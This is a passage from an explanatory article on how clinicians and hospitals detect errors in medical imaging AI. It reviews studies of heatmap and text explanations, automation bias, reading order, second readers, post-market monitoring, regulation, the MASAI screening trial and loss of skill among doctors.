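| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Explanations lowered the faulty classifier's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only the concept scores brought it below 3, and only with a warning. A 3 means indecision, and an undecided hospital might still install the program.

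### Methods that do detect some shortcuts

Two later studies reached more hopeful conclusions, though neither relied on clinicians to notice the fault. In *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023), Sun and colleagues added three kinds of artificial confounder to chest X-rays, then tested five explanation methods and Attri-Net, a network designed to explain its own predictions. Attri-Net and one of the five methods, SHAP, reliably identified the faulty behaviour. The choice of method therefore matters, and a poor result for one kind of heatmap does not mean that every kind will fail. However, Sun and colleagues knew what a correct explanation should highlight because they had added the confounders themselves.

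Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each of three shortcuts, they used images of simple computer-drawn shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the shortcut and 100 that did not. They then trained the second classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. On new networks, it was right for 72% to 83% of heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing. For images in the category linked to the shortcut that did not contain the shortcut itself, accuracy was 84% to 90%. Heatmaps can therefore carry traces of a shortcut that isn't in the image, often in a form that people cannot see.

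A hospital could not easily use this approach. The second classifier had trained on 70 networks with the shortcut it was looking for, so the shortcut was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out on the image. A hospital with a single commercial program and no idea what might be wrong with it would have no such networks to train on.

Explanations have also helped researchers who search for faults deliberately, as with the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model that predicted deaths in hospital and relied strongly on whether a priest had visited. The problem with that feature is obvious once it is named, but a viewer who sees a red patch on an X-ray must work out what it represents.

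### Radiologists who followed less wrong advice

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from heatmaps. Six breast radiologists assessed 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with a program's recommendations, and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps added. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiologists who saw the recommendations before making their own judgement followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

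The heatmaps also seemed to help when the advice came after the radiologist's own judgement. The radiologists changed a correct first answer to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of these readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

The study's raw figures may overstate the benefit. The rate of following wrong advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8%, but the adjusted statistical model gave an odds ratio of 0.56 for following wrong advice when it came first, which would lower the 36.1% to about 24%.

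The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. Everyone saw the heatmaps last, when they already knew the program and were assessing the same mammograms for the third time, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or growing suspicion of the program. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this by choosing at random which clinicians saw heatmaps.

Six readers are also very few. Each supplied 30 of the 180 readings, so if one radiologist had followed no wrong recommendations instead of 20, the overall rate would have fallen by 11 percentage points. Having 180 readings does not make up for having so few readers, because one person's readings tend to resemble each other.

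Expertise could explain part of the difference between the two experiments. A breast radiologist can judge whether a highlighted area contains anything suspicious, while many hospital doctors would find this harder on a chest X-ray. But the least experienced breast radiologists gained the most from heatmaps, and the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. That group had only two people, so this is weak evidence against the idea. In a study of chest X-rays by Gaube and colleagues, explained advice significantly improved the performance of internal medicine and emergency doctors and slightly improved that of radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Less specialised doctors may therefore benefit more from good advice but have more trouble rejecting bad advice.

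The errors also differed between the two studies. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models made related mistakes, such as overdiagnosing pneumonia in old people, and their heatmaps showed the cause. Pesapane and colleagues altered individual recommendations by hand, so the network had no underlying fault for the heatmaps to reveal. Their study therefore tested whether clinicians reject single wrong outputs, not whether they recognise a systematic error.

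AuntMinnieEurope does not report whether the heatmaps the radiologists saw came from the unaltered network. If they did, they explained the network's original assessment, not the advice on the screen. Suppose the network rated a mass harmless and the researchers raised its category. The radiologist would see a worrying recommendation beside a heatmap with no convincing focus, and the mismatch would reveal the error. A network that was really wrong would usually offer no such clue, because its heatmap and its advice would come from the same mistaken calculation. How much the study shows about real errors could therefore depend on where the heatmaps came from.

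Some experiments use heatmaps that no network produced. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a senior radiologist drew them by hand over the areas of each mammogram most likely to show disease. Hand-drawn heatmaps can test how readers respond to a helpful-looking picture, but they cannot expose a fault in a network.

### When heatmaps and written explanations mislead

The experiment by Kayser and colleagues avoids several of these problems. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could interpret chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 with each of four kinds of assistance: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The order was random for each person. The explanations came from the same network as the advice, and the researchers chose the cases so that the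 advice was right 70% of the time.

Averaged over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of assistance. The effect of an explanation depended on whether its quality matched the quality of the advice. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, regardless of whether the diagnosis was right. When the two matched, a heatmap could help participants reject a wrong diagnosis or accept a correct one. But when a good heatmap came with a wrong diagnosis, or a poor one with a correct diagnosis, accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than with no explanation.

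A heatmap is useful only if it tends to look wrong when the diagnosis is wrong. If the network relied on a chest drain to make its diagnosis, the heatmap would not reveal the fault, because it would still highlight the right part of the chest.

It is harder to explain why poor heatmaps alerted these participants but helped Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians so little. One possible reason is that Kayser and colleagues asked participants after each explained image how useful the explanation had been, partly to make them pay attention to it. They also doubled the payment for the best 20% of participants. Clinicians in a busy hospital don't have these added reasons to pay attention.

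Written explanations were riskier. The network produced sentences in the style of a radiologist's report, giving the location, size or severity of a finding. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only the text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The text could describe a real shadow correctly but attribute it to the wrong disease. When the text was relatively accurate but the diagnosis was wrong, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the program than if they had seen no explanation.

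The participants nevertheless liked the text best and heatmaps alone least. On average, they believed the program with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Clinicians' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing an explanation.

When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, accuracy was highest with text and heatmaps combined, 7.1 points above text alone and 4.5 points above heatmaps alone. The combination took longer, at 43 seconds per image compared with 36 for advice alone. The network followed a 2022 design, and newer models write more fluent text, which could make their explanations more accurate or only more persuasive.

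### Scores and example images

Heatmaps leave doctors to guess which features a network used, so some developers build networks that report those features. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested one such network in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. It predicts whether a lung nodule is malignant, but first scores attributes that radiologists also use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge looks. For each attribute, it can also show a prototype, a typical example from the training images.

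Six radiologists assessed 36 nodules. They saw only the network's prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction with attribute scores for another 12, and the prediction with both scores and prototypes for the rest. The prediction was wrong for half of the nodules in each group. When it was right, the radiologists did best with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, this full explanation made them less accurate, while the scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

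The study is too small to measure these effects precisely. Each kind of explanation accompanied only six wrong predictions, and the nodules differed between groups, so one set may have been harder. The radiologists also saw a single slice of each scan instead of the full series they were used to, which may have made them more willing to accept advice. Five of the six said that the scores rather helped them judge malignancy, but an explanation can feel helpful without preventing errors.

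### How strong the clinical evidence is

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with a program's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second gain, about seven more correct answers in 875, was not statistically significant, and practice could account for it because the heatmaps came last.

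The neurosurgeons' result also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether an explanation exposes faults. If an explanation persuades doctors to accept two more of a program's correct answers and one more of its wrong ones, their overall accuracy rises, but they catch fewer errors. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures* reports that radiologists classified suspicious breast masses better with heatmaps and the network's stated certainty, but they could still have missed more of the network's errors. Studies need to report results separately for right and wrong outputs, as Kayser and colleagues and Gallée and colleagues did.

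Other studies in the review measured opinions. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and ease of understanding. In an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, counterfactual explanations, which alter an image until the network's answer changes, did better than two kinds of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Counterfactuals might help clinicians notice a shortcut, because a picture in which only the side marker changes is easier to question than a red patch on a heatmap. To find out, researchers would have to give clinicians a program with a hidden shortcut and ask them what, if anything, was wrong with it.

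## Catching errors in routine practice

If a classifier labels an X-ray that shows pneumonia as normal, the radiologist may still see the disease. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may later notice that the classifier has begun to miss such cases, and the manufacturer can then correct it wherever it is installed. The chance that all three miss an error depends partly on when the radiologist first sees the classifier's answer.

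### Reading before the program's answer appears

A radiologist who diagnoses an image before seeing the program's output makes that initial diagnosis without being influenced by it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared this approach with showing the output from the start. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. A red triangle marked each finding for which the program's confidence was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the output from the start, while the other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the output.

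The triangles influenced both groups, but had more influence on the radiologists who saw them from the start. Those radiologists reported 20% of the findings with a confidence just below 60% and 48% of those just above it. The radiologists who read first reported 25% and 40%.

The effect on errors was small. On findings about which radiologists rarely disagree, those who read first were 66% accurate when the program was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. The standard errors were 4 and 2 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. When the program was right, those who read first were slightly less accurate (94% against 96%). If the program is right on 94% of findings, as it was overall, then on these figures reading first would give, per 1,000 findings, about two more correct answers where the program is wrong and 19 fewer where it is right.

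The radiologists who read the images before seeing the program's output revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of the diagnoses that had differed from the program's. Reading first may therefore protect against a program's errors partly because doctors then ignore its answers, including the correct ones.

### When the reader and the program disagree

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied how radiologists check another reader's work. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or a commercial program. Four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, remove them or add their own.

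Counting each breast separately gave 1,760 double readings. The second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed and cleared 193 of the 394 false alarms. They also dismissed 13 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly.

The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the program as a wrong opinion from a radiologist, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. The final decisions were still worse when the program read first than when a radiologist did, with sensitivity of 85.2% versus 90.7% and specificity of 79.5% versus 83.6%. The program raised so many false alarms that the extra scrutiny did not make up for them.

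Second readers seemed to catch fewer missed cancers when the program read first than when a radiologist did. As first readers, the program and the radiologists had almost the same sensitivity (83.6% and 84.3%), but a second reader raised the program's sensitivity by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the radiologists. This comparison is rough because the first readers' figures cover all the cases, while each second reader saw the program's marks on a random half of them and a radiologist's marks on the rest. But it fits the laboratory finding that people are worse at finding cancers that a program has left unmarked.

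Telling the second readers whether a person or a program had done the first reading raised the rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. This information is easy to add to a screen. One of the researchers works for the program's manufacturer, though the results are hardly favorable to the product.

### Confidence scores and second opinions from software

A confidence score could help a doctor decide which outputs to doubt. However, some of the pathologists discussed earlier ignored low scores on cancers their program had missed, and a program can also be wrong with high confidence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a network's classifications of nine blood cells, each shown with an uncertainty score. Six of the classifications were wrong, and three of those had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. The experts agreed with the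 network in 12 of their 30 answers about the six errors. Nobody judged the cells without scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the scores helped.

Hospitals could instead use a program's confidence to decide who reads an image. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes a test of this on 41,469 past mammograms from the Netherlands. The researchers set the confidence thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The program decided alone on the 38% of examinations for which it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. Its AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it decided alone and 0.87 on the others. Detection and recall rates were almost the same as when two radiologists read every examination. Because the researchers reused decisions that radiologists had already made, the test could not show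 whether radiologists would read differently if they received only the difficult cases.

A hospital usually cannot inspect how a commercial program works, but it can check the program's answers against those of other networks. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks to find bleeding in the brain and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared program on 2,919 CT examinations.

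| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

At least one of the five networks disagreed with 454 of the program's 592 errors (77%). But a warning after every disagreement would have interrupted the radiologist 1,302 times, and the program would have been correct in about two-thirds of those cases. Fang and colleagues therefore warned about a positive result only when two or fewer networks agreed with it, and about a negative result only when none did.

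When 5% of patients had bleeding, these warnings were much more useful for catching the program's false alarms than its missed bleeds. For negative results, unnecessary warnings affected 1.4% of cases, while accuracy could rise by only 0.41%. These gains also depend on the radiologist correcting the error after every justified warning. The system would have marked the 138 errors on which all the networks agreed as deserving more confidence, which is worse than leaving them unmarked. Most of these errors involved very small bleeds or features that looked like blood.

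### Warnings about unfamiliar images

Other software is designed to detect images unlike the training data. The blood cell researchers also tested this on retinal scans, using the AUC to measure how often an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. A common measure based on the network's output probabilities had an AUC of only 0.39 for scans of diseases absent from training, so those scans usually got lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones. The researchers' own method reached 0.98. For chest X-rays sent to the retinal network by mistake, the common measure reached 0.83 and their method 1.00.

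The new method had an AUC of 0.96 even when the unfamiliar scans showed diseases the network had been trained on but came from a different collection. It had apparently detected the change of source. A hospital whose scanner was missing from the training data might therefore get a warning on almost every patient, including those the network could diagnose correctly. There seems to be no published experiment on whether clinicians catch more errors when they see such warnings.

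### Monitoring a hospital's images and outputs

A hospital can look for faults in a program across many patients without waiting for their diagnoses. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tried three such checks at two NHS trusts, using old chest X-rays and two commercial programs (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026). Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

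One check looked for unusual images. A separate network turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and the software measured how far each list was from the average, allowing for how the numbers normally vary together. It marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and most of these had problems such as poor positioning. The researchers had set the limit so that roughly a tenth of ordinary X-rays would exceed it, so readers can learn little about the hospital from the proportion marked, though a sudden rise in that proportion would be more informative.

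Another check followed how often each program reported a finding, using a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. For each X-ray, the software estimated the expected probability p of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. To detect a change that multiplies the odds of a positive output by R, such a chart adds

W = y·ln R − ln(1 − p + R·p)

to a running total after each patient, where y is 1 for a positive output and 0 for a negative one. The total never falls below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it crosses a set limit. With p = 0.10 and R = 2, each positive output adds 0.60 and each negative one subtracts 0.10. At the expected rate of 10%, the total tends to drift back to zero. If the odds double, the rate rises to 18%, and the total gains about 0.03 per patient on average.

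Luis and colleagues looked for a doubling or halving of the odds and found four signals across the two programs. Neither manufacturer had updated its software during the study. Luis and colleagues had set each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a hospital running 40 charts should expect about two false alarms even if nothing has changed. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but switching the program off at once would often be a mistake.

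The researchers also tracked how often four readers at each trust accepted the programs' results over ten sessions. Agreement was stable at one trust but rose at the other, from about 70% to 83% according to their model. The readers there may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the program was reliable. Agreement rates cannot distinguish these explanations without the patients' actual diagnoses. The researchers also lost some evidence because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they collected one trust's data too late.

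### How many confirmed diagnoses a hospital needs

Only confirmed diagnoses show directly whether a program has begun to miss more disease. Suppose its sensitivity for breast cancer has been 85%, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of women with cancer that it needs is approximately

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

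where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The square roots are 0.357 and 0.433, so

n = (0.587 + 0.365)² / 0.10² ≈ 91

If eight in 1,000 women screened have cancer, the hospital must screen about 11,400 women to include 91 with the disease. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 80%, it would need 342 women with cancer, or nearly 43,000 examinations. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the share of women flagged from 5% to 10% takes only about 150 examinations, and the hospital doesn't have to know which women have cancer.

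Late diagnoses also make the fall in sensitivity look smaller. In the earlier example, a program missed 6 of the 40 cancers among a radiologist's patients each year until an update raised this to 12, and the radiologist found 39% of the cancers that the program missed. Suppose the radiologist also accepted every cancer the program found. Soon after screening, the hospital would know about the 34 cancers the program had found and two or three that only the radiologist had found, so the program's sensitivity would appear to be 94%. After the update, it would appear to be 86%. The true sensitivity would have fallen from 85% to 70%, but the hospital could learn this only as the remaining cancers were diagnosed.

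Checking a random sample can reveal errors sooner, at least for disease that is visible on a second look. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report some of the X-rays that a program has cleared without human review. If the program has missed something visible on one in 200 cleared X-rays, radiologists need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

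### From a fault on one scan to a correction

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has followed some faults from scan to correction. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that its staff developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week.

One algorithm outlines arteries in the neck and brain on CT scans so that specialists can build three-dimensional pictures from them. During 2024 it increasingly failed to produce an outline. The specialists reported the failures and drew those outlines from scratch, which raised the median time per case from 19 to 44 minutes. Staff investigated the reports individually but could not find a common cause, because each case looked different.

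At the annual review, the team compared all the failures with the scan settings and found that the algorithm failed when images were larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices were thinner than 0.5 millimetres. Many of the failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, but the algorithm did not fail on every scan from them. The team stopped sending it scans with those settings and began developing a replacement.

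Simpler monitoring caught other problems. When someone changed the name of an MRI series, an algorithm that traces nerve fibres stopped receiving scans, and the team noticed that its weekly scan count had dropped to zero. All these failures left something visibly missing. But a program that misses a tumour still returns a normal-looking result, so nobody has an obvious reason to file a report.

### Incident reports and recalls

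If a hospital reports a fault, the manufacturer or regulator can link it to faults elsewhere. In the United States, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, but reporting other malfunctions is voluntary. Hospitals can easily fail to report a cancer that a program missed, since the radiologist missed it too and the diagnosis may come two years later. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays* warns that adverse event reports are unlikely to be enough for autonomous programs, because people rarely file them for medical devices.

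Recall records give a partial count of detected faults. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024, and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can be a software correction and does not always take the product off the market. Devices without a recall may still have faults, because a manufacturer can recall a product only for a fault it knows about.

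### Monitoring duties in the United States and the European Union

American manufacturers must report adverse events and maintain a quality system for AI devices, as for other devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If they agree on a change control plan with the FDA in advance, they can make the planned changes without a new application. A hospital may therefore receive updated software that regulators have not reviewed again. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises ultrasound departments to recheck automated measurements whenever the software version changes.

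The FDA goes further in draft guidance, saying that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after sale (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). FDA guidance is not binding. Congress has asked the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices in use. In October 2026, the FDA listed AI guidance among its priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

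In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect data on how their products perform in use and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The AI Act of 2024 classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk, requires human oversight, and gives monitoring duties to hospitals as well as manufacturers. As of late 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices in European hospitals. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for such devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

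### What happened in a large screening trial

The Swedish MASAI trial measured what happened to women in ordinary screening, unlike the laboratory studies of automation bias. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. An AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists looked at each mammogram first without the program's marks and then with them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

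*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
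| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that criterion. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The overall gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

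This is strong evidence that automation bias did not make screening worse overall in that programme. Radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers because the program did not mark them, but if so, other detections made up for it. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it cannot show how much the first look without marks, the second reader for high-risk mammograms or the program itself contributed to the result. It also does not show what would happen after a software update or with a different program.

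In an earlier analysis of the trial, AI-supported screening had found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group. Some of these might never have harmed the women, so finding more of them is not purely a benefit.

### Training and loss of skill

AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane and colleagues, who tested heatmaps with breast radiologists, want training on common AI errors and teaching based on cases where doctors and programs disagreed. They have not measured the effects of either proposal. General information about a program may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists such information before the experiment, and the network's advice still did not make them more accurate on average.

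The evidence for checklists has a similar gap. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, radiographers using AI became 20% to 40% less certain of their diagnoses after completing a checklist, but only three changed a diagnosis. Lower certainty is useful only if it occurs mostly when the diagnosis is wrong, and an overall drop does not show whether it did.

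Doctors also need to keep their skill at finding disease without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

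Loss of skill is a plausible cause, but the study compared different patients at different times. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, nearly doubled after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The doctors were also experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when they knew the software was off. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all unaided on the same recordings.
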